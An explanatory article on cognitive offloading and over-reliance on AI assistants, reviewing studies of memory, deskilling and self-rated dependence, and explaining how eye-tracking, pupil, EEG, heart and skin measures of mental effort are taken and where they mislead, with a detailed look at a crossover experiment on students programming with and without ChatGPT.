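# Cognitive offloading and over-reliance on AI assistants, and how they are measured

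## What cognitive offloading and over-reliance are

Cognitive offloading is the use of an outside aid to reduce the mental work a task demands. People do it when they write a shopping list, set a phone reminder, use a calculator or look up a date online. Over-reliance on AI is narrower and means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong and the person should have rejected it. Researchers who study generative AI assistants such as ChatGPT now use both terms often. They want to know how much thinking people hand to these systems, how often people accept bad answers, and what happens to people's own abilities over time.

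*Cognitive Offloading*, a 2016 review by the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert, gives the standard definition of offloading as physical action that changes what a task requires a person to process, so that the task takes less mental effort. Tilting your head to look at a rotated picture counts. The definition doesn't require a computer or imply harm. According to *Get the unbalance right*, people in experiments on reminders tend to offload more than they need to, and those with less confidence in their own performance do it more.

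### When the aid can reason and write

A shopping list stores information and a calculator does sums, but the person still decides what to buy and which sums to do. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* that generative AI can also take over reasoning, synthesis and evaluation. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for a market analysis gets conclusions as well as written text.

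A search engine points to information, whereas a chatbot turns it into fluent prose that resembles the user's own reasoning. *Doom Researching* (2026) suggests that this could make it harder for people to tell what they know from what they can look up. Unlike a shopping list, which contains only its writer's mistakes, a chatbot can also introduce new ones, so someone has to do the added mental work of checking its output.

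Worries that tools weaken the mind go back at least to Plato, whose Socrates warned that writing would weaken memory. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) leave open whether generative AI differs from earlier tools. They suggest it might, because it takes over the composition of thought, which older tools left to the user, but they call this a hypothesis with early and limited support. They also note that calculators did not erode school mathematics, and they cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. The meta-analysis is weak reassurance, since it concerns general technology use in later life, and people with better cognition may simply use more technology.

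### Four problems in one office

Offloading, over-reliance, failing to learn a skill and losing a skill can each occur without the others, though people often treat them as one thing. Maria, for example, drafts a quarterly report on rent arrears for a housing charity with a chatbot open beside the document.

Maria has written forty of these reports. She has the chatbot sort her interview notes by district, checks the result against the originals, and writes the analysis herself. This is offloading without over-reliance, because she has accepted no errors and still practices analysis, the skill that matters.

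Suppose Maria works out by hand that arrears rose 12 percent and asks the chatbot to check. It returns 21 percent, and she overwrites her correct figure. This is over-reliance without offloading, since she did the whole calculation herself. Researchers who study older automated systems call this habit automation bias, and *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes two forms. In the weak form, people follow the system without checking contrary evidence that is easily available. In the strong form, they follow it despite knowing of that evidence. Maria's overwriting is an example of the strong form. It would have been the weak form if she had pasted in the 21 percent without opening her spreadsheet.

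Her new colleague Tom has never structured such a report. He lets the chatbot do it, the structure is sound, and he is right to accept it. Tom has not over-relied on anything, and he has lost no skill because he had none to lose. He may just be unable to do the job himself next quarter. (He could also close the chatbot, struggle through alone with no feedback, and learn equally little, so failing to learn doesn't require offloading either.)

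Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person once had. If Maria lets the chatbot write her summaries for two years and then writes worse ones than she used to, she has lost skill, even if she caught every error the chatbot made. She could also lose skill if a promotion meant she no longer worked on reports.

Over-reliance, deskilling and failure to learn each require different evidence, and a single score at the end of a chatbot session can't establish any of them. To detect over-reliance, researchers need AI outputs they know are wrong. To detect deskilling, they need a record of how well the same person performed before using the AI. To detect a failure to learn, they need to compare the learner with a similar learner who worked without the AI.

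### Faster now, less remembered later

The clearest demonstration of offloading's drawbacks comes from a study without AI. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) ran three experiments with 172 participants each. Participants used a tablet to copy an arrangement of everyday objects from a model window into an empty one. They could see only one window at a time but could switch as often as they liked. Someone who looks back constantly is relying on the screen instead of the memory needed to place seven objects after one look.

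In the first experiment, the researchers added a two-second delay for half the participants whenever they looked back at the model. Those participants opened the model 2.3 times per pattern, compared with 3.6 times for the group without the delay. The group without the delay finished each 12-object pattern faster (49 seconds versus 55, after subtracting the delay itself) and made no more errors. But on an unexpected memory test afterward, they put only 5.9 of 12 objects in the right place, compared with 7.1 for the delayed group.

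The second experiment used eight objects and warned half the participants about the test. Those who were warned looked back less and remembered more. This seems to suggest that the capacity freed by offloading goes unused, but the third experiment complicates that interpretation. In it, the researchers forced half the participants to offload as much as possible by letting them place only one object per look.

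| Group in the third experiment | Seconds per pattern | Objects correctly placed in memory test (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Free to choose, no warning | 42.6 | 4.7 |
| Free to choose, warned | 45.4 | 5.2 |
| Forced to offload, no warning | 35.4 | 1.8 |
| Forced to offload, warned | 45.4 | 4.2 |

Forced offloading severely impaired memory when people had no warning. Those who were warned nearly made up the loss, but they took ten seconds longer per pattern than unwarned forced copiers, which erased the speed advantage. They presumably spent that time memorising, though this is a guess, and the test of whether the warning slowed forced copiers more than free ones was not significant (p = 0.10). So offloading need not damage memory if the person wants to remember and takes the extra time to do so.

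Applying these results to chatbots requires care. The participants were mostly students, and the memory test came later in the same session. Their memory for particular objects suffered, but they did not get worse at copying patterns. The experiments show a trade-off between present speed and later recall, but they do not establish how offloading affects skill.

### The Google effect

A much more famous result has weaker support. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments in *Science* under the title "Google Effects on Memory". They reported that people who expect to have access to information later recall less of it and more about where to find it. They also reported that hard trivia questions make people think of the internet. After a block of hard questions, participants were slower to name the colour of computer-related words such as "Google", supposedly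 because the meaning of the words distracted them.

The second claim has failed to replicate. Camerer and colleagues repeated the colour-naming experiment in a large 2018 project and found no significant effect in the first round (p = 0.26) or in the two rounds combined (p = 0.45), according to FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a database of replications. The experiment was one of eight that failed to replicate among 21 prominent studies, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018). Sparrow objected that the replication used outdated words, showed them repeatedly, and gave participants a number to memorise once per block, whereas the original gave them one before every word.

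Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a Google Stroop*, changed all three things and still did not find the predicted slowdown. After hard questions, his 89 analysed participants took 821 milliseconds on computer words and 825 on ordinary ones. The data were about five times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did. However, he departed from his registered plan by excluding people over 44.

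Both failures concern the colour-naming experiment, not the memory finding. This distinction is often missed; Margondai and colleagues, for instance, cite the whole 2011 paper "as lineage rather than evidence". Later work has given the memory finding more support, at least when participants had reason to trust that the computer would save their information. *Digital amnesia* reports a similar effect, in which people who took screenshots of artworks remembered them worse than people who only looked. None of this shows that the effect is specific to the internet. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, observed that the 2011 participants typed trivia into a computer without going online, and that writing it in a notebook might have had the same effect.

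### Dependent and autonomous offloading

One proposal for distinguishing harmful offloading from harmless offloading is to look at what people hand over. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) uses the term "answer offloading" for handing over the work that a task is meant to teach. By this standard, Tom's use of a chatbot to structure his report is a problem if the charity wanted him to learn, but not if it only wanted the report by Friday.

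Zhu and colleagues instead distinguish two ways of using AI. In dependent offloading, the user lets the AI do the thinking and accepts its complete answer with little evaluation. In autonomous offloading, the user treats the output as a starting point, compares it with their own reasoning and keeps control of the final product. The researchers surveyed 589 people, mostly Chinese university students, three times at two-week intervals. The two habits were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.08), so a person who does one may also do the other.

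People who did more dependent offloading tended to be less confident four weeks later that they could do similar tasks without AI (a correlation of −0.23), while those who did more autonomous offloading tended to be more confident (0.20). Both kinds of offloading had the same correlation (0.22) with feeling that AI made work faster and easier. If these results hold up, people can't tell from this feeling which kind of offloading they are doing.

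The survey provides decent evidence that there are two habits, but very little evidence of what either one does to a person. Every outcome was self-rated rather than tested. The researchers also didn't measure the outcomes at the start, so people who already doubted their abilities may have been the ones who relied on AI.

### Is cognitive surrender something different?

Dependent offloading sounds similar to "cognitive surrender", a new term that Shaw and Nave (2026) use in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that its judgment replaces the user's own. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast intuitive system and a slow deliberate one. Shaw and Nave add AI as a third system outside the brain, and surrender happens when it overrides the other two. They distinguish surrender from offloading, which they describe as the strategic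 outsourcing of a discrete task, as with a calculator. Their experiments tested whether people's accuracy rises and falls with the AI's accuracy.

Surrender also differs from over-reliance because a person can surrender to a correct answer. If Maria pastes in a chatbot's conclusion without reading it and the conclusion is right, she has surrendered without over-relying.

Researchers disagree about whether surrender differs from offloading in kind or only in degree. *PAUSE* (2026) adopts Shaw and Nave's vocabulary but puts the two on a single spectrum. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) goes further and treats even handing over beliefs as a form of offloading. It considers this a special case because a belief guides later action and inference in a way that a stored phone number does not.

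Shaw and Nave's calculator example supports their distinction between offloading and "surrender" less than it seems to. People rarely scrutinise a calculator's output and readily adopt the result as their own, so lack of scrutiny can't be the whole difference. A calculator user still decides which sum to do and what to make of the answer, while a person who adopts a chatbot's conclusion may do neither. But there are many intermediate cases, such as someone who skims the reasoning or checks one figure in five. To show a difference in kind, researchers would need evidence of a break between the two states. A tendency to follow the AI's answers isn't enough, because someone who had sensibly concluded that the AI is usually right would follow them too. For now, "surrender" is best read as a name for a pattern of behaviour.

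### Why assisted performance can't stand in for unassisted performance

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task while the AI is available, and unassisted performance is how well the same person does it without the AI. Assisted performance measures the person and the AI together, and the more often the person adopts the AI's answers, the less we can learn about the person from it.

A person's score with AI assistance can hide a decline in their own ability. Suppose someone adopts the AI's answer on a share *r* of questions, regardless of whether it is right, and answers the rest alone. If the AI is right with probability *a* and the person with probability *p*, the expected assisted score is *ra* + (1 − *r*)*p*. Let *r* be 80 percent, *a* 95 percent and *p* 70 percent, and the score is 90 percent. If the person's own ability then drops from 70 to 50 percent, the assisted score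 falls only to 86 percent. If an update also makes the AI perfect, the score returns to 90 percent despite the person's 20-point loss of ability.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 students. Access to GPT-4 raised scores during mathematics practice by 48 percent but lowered scores on a later exam without it by 17 percent.

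Relying on an AI assistant may also reduce understanding. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and developers write one small program alone and another with a chatbot, then look for errors the experimenter had planted in each. Participants programmed significantly faster with the chatbot, but when looking for errors, they were on average 20 percent faster with the code they had written alone and found 11 percent more of the errors. The researchers call this lack of understanding cognitive debt. The sample is small and each program was a single method, so the percentages are rough.

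Maria's unassisted score matters when her chatbot is down, or when it wrongly returns 21 percent and she is the only person in a position to notice. But if she always has the chatbot and it is always right, her employer has little reason to care how she would do without it. The unassisted score is therefore not automatically the "true" one.

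## How mental effort is measured from the eyes, brain and body

A test without the AI shows what someone can do afterwards, but not how hard they were thinking while the chatbot was open. Mental effort is how much of their limited attention and working memory a person puts into a task. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they record signals that tend to change with it, such as where people look, how wide their pupils are, how often they blink and the electrical activity at their scalp. All of these also change for reasons unrelated to effort, and opening a chatbot on the screen introduces several such reasons.

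### Where people look

An eye tracker films the eyes and estimates where on the screen a person is looking, often more than a hundred times a second. As a person looks across a page, their gaze rests on one spot for a fraction of a second (a fixation) and then jumps to another (a saccade).

Researchers usually treat longer fixations as a sign of more effort because they assume people keep looking at something until they have made sense of it. Software calculates the mean fixation duration by dividing the total time spent in fixations by the number of fixations, as Elfares, Çalıklı and Khamis describe in *GazeCopilot* (2025).

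The number of fixations is harder to interpret. Elfares and colleagues take many fixations per second as a sign that a programmer is struggling to find the relevant code. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) recorded 60 computer science students programming with and without ChatGPT. They made no firm prediction about the count, because a hard task can also make people concentrate on fewer places. The count also tends to fall as fixations get longer. If each jump between fixations takes 50 milliseconds, a person can make about 3.3 fixations of 250 milliseconds in a second but only 2.5 of 350 milliseconds.

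Whether short fixations indicate low or high mental effort depends on the task. They suggest low effort in someone skimming an easy text, but high effort in someone tracking several moving targets in a game, according to *GazeMind* (2026), which presents a Meta system for estimating mental effort through smart glasses.

Researchers also draw boxes around parts of the screen and calculate what share of the time people spent looking at each. If someone looks at the chat panel for 5 minutes of a 20-minute session, its share is 25 percent. The share doesn't show whether they were checking the chatbot's figures against their own or staring at one sentence while their mind wandered. It also depends on how much the chatbot writes, since long answers take longer to read.

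Gaze measures can disagree with other signs of effort. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, analysed data from 34 people reading news articles, some of which carried a one-line notice that AI had helped produce them. The notice increased total fixation time and the total number of saccades over the whole article, but pupil size and self-rated workload did not differ significantly. The researchers concluded that the notice drew attention without adding mental effort. That is plausible, but both totals also grow when someone reads for longer.

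### Why hard thinking widens the pupil

In the iris, the sphincter muscle narrows the pupil and the dilator muscle widens it. *Pupil dilation as an index of effort in cognitive control tasks* explains how a demanding task can affect both. In the proposed pathway, brain areas that detect the demand send signals to the locus coeruleus, a small group of brainstem cells that releases noradrenaline and helps control arousal. As arousal rises, sympathetic nerves activate the dilator, and the parasympathetic nerves that tighten the sphincter become less active. Other things that raise arousal, such as an alarming email, can also widen the pupil.

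The changes from effort are tiny. Pupils range from about 2 to 8 millimetres across, and Mathôt and Vilotijević (2022), in *Methods in cognitive pupillometry*, contrast a 4-millimetre narrowing after a flash of light with a 0.1-millimetre widening during a challenging calculation. Researchers therefore look at the change from a baseline, which they record before the task or at its very start:

mean dilation = (1/*M*) × Σ(*Pᵢ* − *B*)

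Here *B* is the baseline, *Pᵢ* is the pupil size in one sample, and *M* is the number of samples. Suppose Maria's pupil averages 3.40 mm while she looks at a blank page and 3.62 mm while she works out why arrears rose. Her mean dilation is 3.62 − 3.40 = 0.22 mm.

An experiment without AI shows that this is a realistic size. In *Arousal-based pupil modulation is dictated by luminance*, Pan, Klímová and colleagues (2022) had participants listen to arithmetic problems and judge whether each answer was right. The easy problems added one to a number, and the hard ones subtracted a two-digit number. Meanwhile, the screen went through ten brightness levels, each lasting a minute. Because the problems were spoken, their difficulty didn't affect what participants saw.

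Among the 19 people Pan and colleagues analysed, pupils were wider during hard sums than easy ones at every screen brightness, but the difference was much smaller on the brightest screens than on dark ones. In the fitted curves, the maximum pupil size, which occurs on dark screens, was 7.14 mm with easy sums and 7.35 mm with hard ones. Pan and colleagues suggest using screens of roughly 5 to 37 candela per square metre, a standard unit of screen brightness. A white page on an office monitor is usually brighter than that, so ordinary office work is a poor setting for measuring effort from the pupil.

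The baseline is also a problem. In laboratory experiments, researchers typically take a fresh baseline for each of many short trials, but a chatbot session has no trials. Elfares and colleagues took one baseline from the first 60 milliseconds of a coding session and counted an average dilation above 0.1 mm as high effort. Their formula subtracts that baseline from every sample, so a baseline that is 0.1 mm too low makes the final average 0.1 mm too high, however long the session lasts.

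Errors of that size are easy to make. *The impact of the pupil size artifact on pupil-based eye-tracking data* measured people's pupils while they read several pages under constant light. For the typical reader, the middle 95 percent of measurements spanned 0.78 mm in bright conditions and 1.38 mm in medium ones, about 8 to 14 times the 0.1 mm threshold. Pupil size may also drift in one direction. Most of Pan's participants had smaller pupils later in the session, so if everyone in an experiment used the AI second, AI use could look less effortful than it was. Researchers can deal with this by varying which participants use the AI first.

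### How a chat window can hide the effort

Suppose Maria repeats the analysis on a dark screen, this time with a white chat window open beside her document. She thinks just as hard, but the extra light narrows her pupil by 0.22 mm.

| Situation | Change from effort | Change from light | Pupil size | Calculated dilation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone on a dark screen | +0.22 mm | 0 | 3.62 mm | 0.22 mm |
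| Works as hard with a white chat window open | +0.22 mm | −0.22 mm | 3.40 mm | 0 |
| Makes no extra effort, but the screen gets darker | 0 | +0.22 mm | 3.62 mm | 0.22 mm |

A researcher who ignored the light would conclude that Maria stopped thinking hard once she had the chatbot, and would also infer effort in the last row, where there was none.

The change in lighting would not have to be extreme to do this. In the reading study with constant light, the median pupil size was 2.89 mm in the bright condition and 5.32 mm in the dark one, and *Optical and motor changes associated with lighting and near vision tasks* reports a similar spread for people reading on tablets and e-readers. Maria's 0.22 mm is about 9 percent of the difference between the bright and dark medians.

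Matching the brightness of the two screens makes pupil sizes easier to compare. Burelli and colleagues kept the layout the same by showing students a static web page, such as Google's homepage, where the chatbot would otherwise have been. But the pupil responds more to brightness near the point of gaze than at the edge of vision, so two people with identical screens can have different pupil sizes if one looks at the white panel more.

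Even when brightness is matched, three other effects on pupil measurements could make a chatbot user seem to be working less hard than someone writing without AI. Mathôt and Vilotijević note that visual change or movement narrows the pupil, and many chatbots display their answers a few words at a time. Pressing a key widens the pupil slightly, and someone writing without AI probably types more. When a person looks at a chatbot panel off to one side, the camera may see the pupil at an angle, which makes it appear smaller than it is.

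For these reasons, Mathôt and Vilotijević recommend keeping the display constant, keeping the eyes still and measuring the pupil while participants do nothing else. People rarely use chatbots under these conditions. A more practical check would be to record a separate baseline for each screen layout while people look at it without working, though this would not remove the effects of typing or moving text.

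A narrower pupil doesn't necessarily mean worse attention. White backgrounds narrow the pupil, yet people proofreading dark text on white read faster and find more mistakes than those reading light text on black, according to *The effect of pupil size and peripheral brightness on detection and discrimination*.

### Blinks

A blink briefly cuts off vision, so people tend to blink less when they need to take in a lot of visual detail. A low blink rate can therefore be a sign of effort during reading. Burelli and colleagues expected students to blink less when programming alone, because they would have to keep inspecting diagrams and code.

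The rule doesn't apply to every kind of mental work. Cho (2021), in *Rethinking Eye-blink*, cites evidence that people blink less than at rest when reading but more when speaking. A participant who explains their reasoning aloud might therefore blink more even though the task is hard. Cho also reports that blink rate responds to visual demands, as in searching or driving, but not reliably to difficulty itself. Someone who looks away from a dense spreadsheet to wait for a chatbot's answer may blink more simply because there is less to see.

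Tiredness affects blinks too. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) describes a study on real roads in which longer eyelid closures and longer total blinking time were signs of drowsiness in severely sleep-deprived drivers. In a long experiment, a change in blinking may mean that people are sleepy.

Counting blinks also takes some guesswork. Burelli and colleagues' software counted a blink when the eye tracker lost the eye for 200 to 400 milliseconds (30 to 60 missing samples in a row at 150 samples per second). This rule would miss a blink of 150 milliseconds and could count a loss of signal that had some other cause.

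### Brain waves

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to pick up tiny voltage changes that large groups of brain cells produce together. Software splits the recording into frequencies and measures the power of each, as an audio program can separate bass from treble. Theta waves repeat about 4 to 8 times a second and alpha waves about 8 to 13 times.

When a task demands more working memory, theta power tends to rise at the front of the head and alpha power tends to fall towards the back. Dividing theta by alpha combines the two changes into a single number that rises with workload. *The Vibe Paradox* (2026), a study of programming with AI, calculates this ratio for every two-second stretch of recording and compares it with the same person's ratio at rest with their eyes open:

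load = ln(task ratio ÷ resting ratio)

Suppose someone has a theta power of 6 and an alpha power of 10 at rest, which gives a theta-to-alpha ratio of 0.6. During the task both are 7.5, so the ratio is 1.0 and the load is ln(1.0 ÷ 0.6), or about 0.51. A load of zero would mean the ratio was the same as at rest, and a negative load would mean it was lower.

The ratio depends on the comparison period, because someone who is already worrying about the experiment while supposedly resting has less room to rise. Changes in alertness also affect frontal theta and parietal alpha, so a tired participant's ratio can shift while the task stays the same. Blinks and muscle movements add electrical signals of their own, which researchers try to remove with software. Sometimes there is nothing usable to clean: the researchers behind *The Vibe Paradox* had to discard the EEG from two sessions because the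 headset recorded no usable signal. (A well-known study of essay writing with ChatGPT used a different EEG measure, connectivity, which concerns how activity in separate parts of the brain varies together.)

### Heartbeat and sweat

Mental demands can activate the sympathetic nervous system, which speeds up the heart and makes the sweat glands more active. Researchers can detect both changes with a wristband.

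The time between heartbeats varies slightly even when a person sits still, and this variability tends to fall under mental strain. A common measure, RMSSD, is the square root of the average squared difference between consecutive intervals. For intervals of 800, 840, 810 and 850 milliseconds, the differences are 40, −30 and 40, and the RMSSD is about 37 milliseconds. Another measure, the LF/HF ratio, compares slow and fast rhythms in the heartbeat and tends to rise with effort. Exercise, breathing and stress also affect these measures.

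Plain heart rate seems to be a weak indicator of mental effort. Pan and colleagues recorded 68.1 beats per minute during hard sums and 66.6 during easy ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), although the same people's pupils clearly responded.

Skin conductance rises with sweat, which helps a small current pass through the skin. Researchers separate the slowly changing level from brief peaks, which can follow a surprise. A higher level suggests more arousal, but it is unclear whether AI should produce more or fewer peaks. Burelli and colleagues pointed out that a student may feel less strain overall with AI but still be surprised to discover that its code is wrong. Researchers can't distinguish that surprise from concentration, annoyance or nerves using the sensor's readings.

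### How well the signals track difficulty

The simplest way to validate a measure is to make a task harder and check whether the measure changes. *An experiment to explore the sensitivity of measuring mental effort* did this with 48 people, mostly university students, who played a version of Tetris that ranged from very easy to extremely challenging. Their average pupil diameter correlated significantly with difficulty and distinguished between levels. Two neural networks trained on part of the data had only limited success in predicting effort from new pupil data. The blink results were inconclusive because the eye tracker could not detect blinks accurately enough.

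The Tetris result is useful evidence that an ordinary eye tracker can detect differences in effort during a continuous activity, rather than only in a series of spaced trials. But Tetris usually gets harder by getting faster. If that happened here, players at higher levels also pressed more keys and felt more time pressure, both of which could have widened their pupils. The gap between the game's easiest and hardest levels is also much larger than the gap between, say, writing a report with and without a chatbot. Pan's spoken sums are cleaner evidence that difficulty itself affects pupil size, though the task is much less natural.

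*A Review of the Use of Gaze and Pupil Metrics* notes that researchers who compare several eye measures often find pupil diameter the most consistent marker of mental effort. The review covers games and simulations that involve movement, so its conclusion may not hold for people reading a chatbot's answers.

### People whose eyes mislead the software

A measure of mental effort can work for a group and still be wrong about many of its members. *GazeMind* recorded 152 people as they solved reading problems, played a card game and did a memory task with spoken letters. Every 15 to 30 seconds, participants said how much mental effort they were making. The study trained standard classifiers on some participants and used them to label the effort of others as low, moderate or high. The labels were right 33 to 38 percent of the time, while random guessing would be right about 33 percent of the time.

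The researchers found three types of people. "High-Reactors" had large pupils that changed a lot, "Low-Reactors" had pupils that changed little, and "Restless" people blinked about twice as often as everyone else. In one case, a participant had naturally small pupils and was making little effort, but the language model GPT-4o classified the effort as high. (Small pupils would normally suggest the opposite, so it made two mistakes at once.)

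Giving GPT-4o rules for each task and a profile of each user raised its accuracy from 40 to 49 percent, and adding labelled examples from similar people raised it to 63 percent. Accuracy here means agreement with people's own ratings, which may be wrong. If an employer used such a system to check whether staff were thinking, its results would still differ from the staff's own ratings more than a third of the time.

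Pupils also shrink with age, from an average of about 5 mm at age 20 to 3.5 mm at age 80 at one screen brightness, according to *Early ERPs to faces*. A study that compared young chatbot users with older non-users could therefore find a large difference in raw pupil size unrelated to AI.

Testing the same person with and without the AI is better than comparing two separate groups, because people differ so much. In Burelli's study, the presence of AI and the order of the tasks together explained less than 10 percent of the variation in nearly every signal. Adding stable differences between people often raised the explained share to between 40 and 80 percent.

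Subtracting a baseline removes only part of this problem, because it corrects for differences in pupil size between people but not for differences in how strongly their pupils react. If the same increase in effort widens one person's pupils by 0.25 mm and another's by 0.05 mm, the second person will still look less engaged. In Pan's study, some participants' pupils responded to hard sums at every screen brightness, while others' responded mainly on dim or medium screens.

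### Why ten measures often produce a finding

Studies that record the eyes, brain and body can easily produce ten or more measures. Researchers commonly call a difference significant if one at least as large would appear less than 5 percent of the time when there was no real difference. With ten independent measures and no real effect on any of them, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Analysing the first and second tasks separately raises that chance further.

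A common safeguard is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate, meaning the share of accepted findings that one would expect to be false. Researchers rank their p-values from smallest to largest and give each a limit equal to 0.05 times its rank, divided by the number of tests. They then find the largest p-value that is within its limit and accept that result along with all those that have smaller p-values. Here is an invented example with five measures:

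| Rank | Measure | p-value | Limit | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blink rate | 0.004 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | Theta/alpha ratio | 0.018 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | Pupil dilation | 0.035 | 0.03 | No |
| 4 | Fixation duration | 0.041 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | Skin conductance | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

Without the correction, the researchers would have reported four findings instead of two.

Whether the theta/alpha result is significant depends on which tests are corrected together. Burelli and colleagues corrected the EEG, gaze, heart and skin measures separately, so they grouped the theta/alpha ratio with only one other EEG measure. In their analysis of the first task, this correction raised the ratio's p-value from 0.02 to 0.04, which is still significant. Correcting all ten measures together would have raised it to about 0.2. Separate groups are defensible because the researchers had different reasons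 for expecting each kind of signal to change, but a result that depends on the grouping needs replication.

The correction also doesn't remove bias. If a bright chat window narrows everyone's pupils, the difference is real and will remain after any statistical adjustment, but it isn't a difference in effort. The correction also can't make up for treating repeated measurements of one person as if they came from different people. Burelli's software used 60-second windows that overlapped by 80 percent, so a new one began every 12 seconds and each student contributed hundreds. The researchers used models that accounted for which windows came from the same student.

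### From a signal to learning

A study that finds weaker signs of effort with AI, such as less pupil dilation, is of interest mainly because readers infer that people engaged less with the work and therefore learned less. That inference takes three steps: from the signal to effort, from effort to engagement, and from engagement to learning. Even if each step had an 80 percent chance of being right given the one before, the chance that all three were right would be only about 51 percent.

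Inferring effort from a signal fails when something else changes the signal, as Maria's white chat window did. Hard thinking widens the pupil, but other things can too, so a wide pupil doesn't prove that someone is thinking hard. The inference is more convincing if several signals change in the expected direction and the researchers have ruled out light, typing and tiredness as causes. Agreement between signals isn't enough on its own, because stress can affect the pupils, heart and skin together.

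Engagement means thinking about the substance of the task, but people can also put effort into other things. Maria's new colleague Tom might work hard at phrasing prompts and switching between windows without considering how to structure his report. Maria, who has more practice, might analyse the arrears carefully with little effort. She could also lower her total effort by offloading the work of sorting her notes, without doing any less analysis.

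Zhi and Lee, in *Combining Structured Tasks and Behavioral Logs for Measuring AI’s Impact on Cognition*, recommend combining performance tests with logs of typing, clicks and the documents people open. In their experiment, 393 people wrote essays based on a set of documents, with access to a chatbot at different times or not at all. Access from the start improved the essays when time was short but made them worse when there was enough time. Participants rarely copied the chatbot's text directly, so counting copied passages would have missed its influence. However, a log showing that someone opened a document doesn't prove they understood it.

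People can be engaged and still not learn, because they may practise a mistaken method or never find out that their answer was wrong. A clear explanation can also help someone learn with less effort than struggling alone. The essays don't settle whether engagement led to learning, because many of them measured performance with assistance.

To check the last step, researchers would have to test the same people whose signals they recorded, later and without AI. They would also need to test them at the start, because someone who already knows the subject may find the session easy and do well afterwards, which could make low effort look like the cause of a high score.

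## Two programming experiments with eye trackers

Programmers took up AI assistants long before anyone measured how hard they think while using them. When Al Haque, Brown and colleagues (2025) planned an experiment on programmers' mental load in *Towards Decoding Developer Cognition in the Age of AI Assistants*, they found "little to no work" that had measured it in practice. Two experiments published in 2026 have begun to do so. An experiment with students in Italy and Denmark recorded brain, eye, heart and skin signals but did not test what the students learned. An Australian experiment tested what students remembered but lost much of its sensor data.

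### Sixty students in Bari and Copenhagen

Burelli and colleagues recruited 34 computer science students at the University of Bari and 26 at the IT University of Copenhagen. Just under half were undergraduates, the rest were master's or doctoral students, and 82 percent used AI tools every day. Each student spent 20 minutes on one Java program with ChatGPT and 20 minutes on another without it. One program had to choose between a phone's wi-fi and mobile data connections, and the other had to run a shopping basket and take payment.

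The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four sequences, so that students used AI first as often as second, and equally often with each program. The advantage of this crossover design is that it compares each student with themselves.

The researchers described the programs mostly in diagrams to discourage students from pasting the whole task into ChatGPT. Students had to understand a diagram before they could ask for much, so they could hand over less of the work than in ordinary AI-assisted programming. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

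Both sites used the same model of eye tracker, but Bari recorded EEG with a wireless headset with 8 electrodes, and Copenhagen used a laboratory system with 64. For the theta part of the theta/alpha ratio, Copenhagen averaged 15 electrodes at the front of the head, while Bari had only two. Those two sit towards the sides, whereas the theta activity that rises with effort is usually strongest near the midline. Only Bari had wristbands, so the heart and skin results come from 34 students.

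### What the researchers predicted and what they changed

Burelli and colleagues registered the study in advance as a confirmatory one, with four hypotheses:

- Students' physiological signals would differ with and without AI.
- The size of that difference would depend on their experience.
- The signals would correlate with the quality of their code in both conditions.
- The match between students' own ratings and objective measures would differ with and without AI.

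The hypothesis about signals is easy to satisfy, since a difference in any one of ten measures would count. The paper does give an expected direction for seven of the ten, including a lower theta/alpha ratio and more blinking with AI. (On blinking it is inconsistent, because the caption of the same table calls the direction uncertain.)

The researchers planned to use the eye tracker to measure the length of the gaze path, and to explore how long students looked at each part of the screen and how often their gaze moved between parts. They replaced all of these measures with the number of fixations, their average duration and the blink rate. They had not registered blink rate, and they did not analyse pupil size. Dropping the original measures is a loss, because the time students spent looking at the chat panel, the code and the diagrams would have helped to explain any difference in the other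 signals.

The researchers had also planned to score the programs in three ways: the time students took, the share of automatic tests each program passed, and a manual score for how much of the program was correct. Everyone used the full 20 minutes, and no submission compiled and ran against the tests, with or without ChatGPT, which left only the manual score. Two researchers graded a sample independently and, after a first round of calibration, agreed closely (a weighted kappa of 0.88 for one program and 0.89 for the other, where 1 is perfect agreement).

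Finally, the registered plan included the site in the statistical models, but the published analysis left it out. The researchers argue that each student belongs to one site, so the model's adjustment for each student's usual level already covers any difference between sites. That adjustment works if one headset gives higher readings overall, but not if one is better at detecting the effect of AI. This is a reasonable worry because one site's headset has two frontal electrodes and the other's has 15.

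### Two differences out of ten

Eight of the ten measures showed no significant difference with AI on either task. The other two each showed one, but on different tasks.

| Measure | Difference with AI, first task | Difference with AI, second task |
|---|---|---|
| Theta/alpha ratio | −1.16 (corrected p = 0.04) | 0.15 (corrected p = 0.79) |
| Blink rate | 0.09 (corrected p = 0.87) | 1.76 (corrected p < 0.01) |

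The blink figures are probably blinks per minute, since the software worked in 60-second windows. The theta/alpha figures have no everyday unit, because the researchers adjusted the EEG to each student's resting level.

Burelli and colleagues also report a lower theta/alpha ratio with AI in the full sample (−1.11, corrected p = 0.01). This adds little independent confirmation because it is nearly the same comparison as the previous one. In their model, the effect of AI can differ between the first and second task, and the first task is the reference point, so −1.11 is the estimated effect in the first task, not an average over both.

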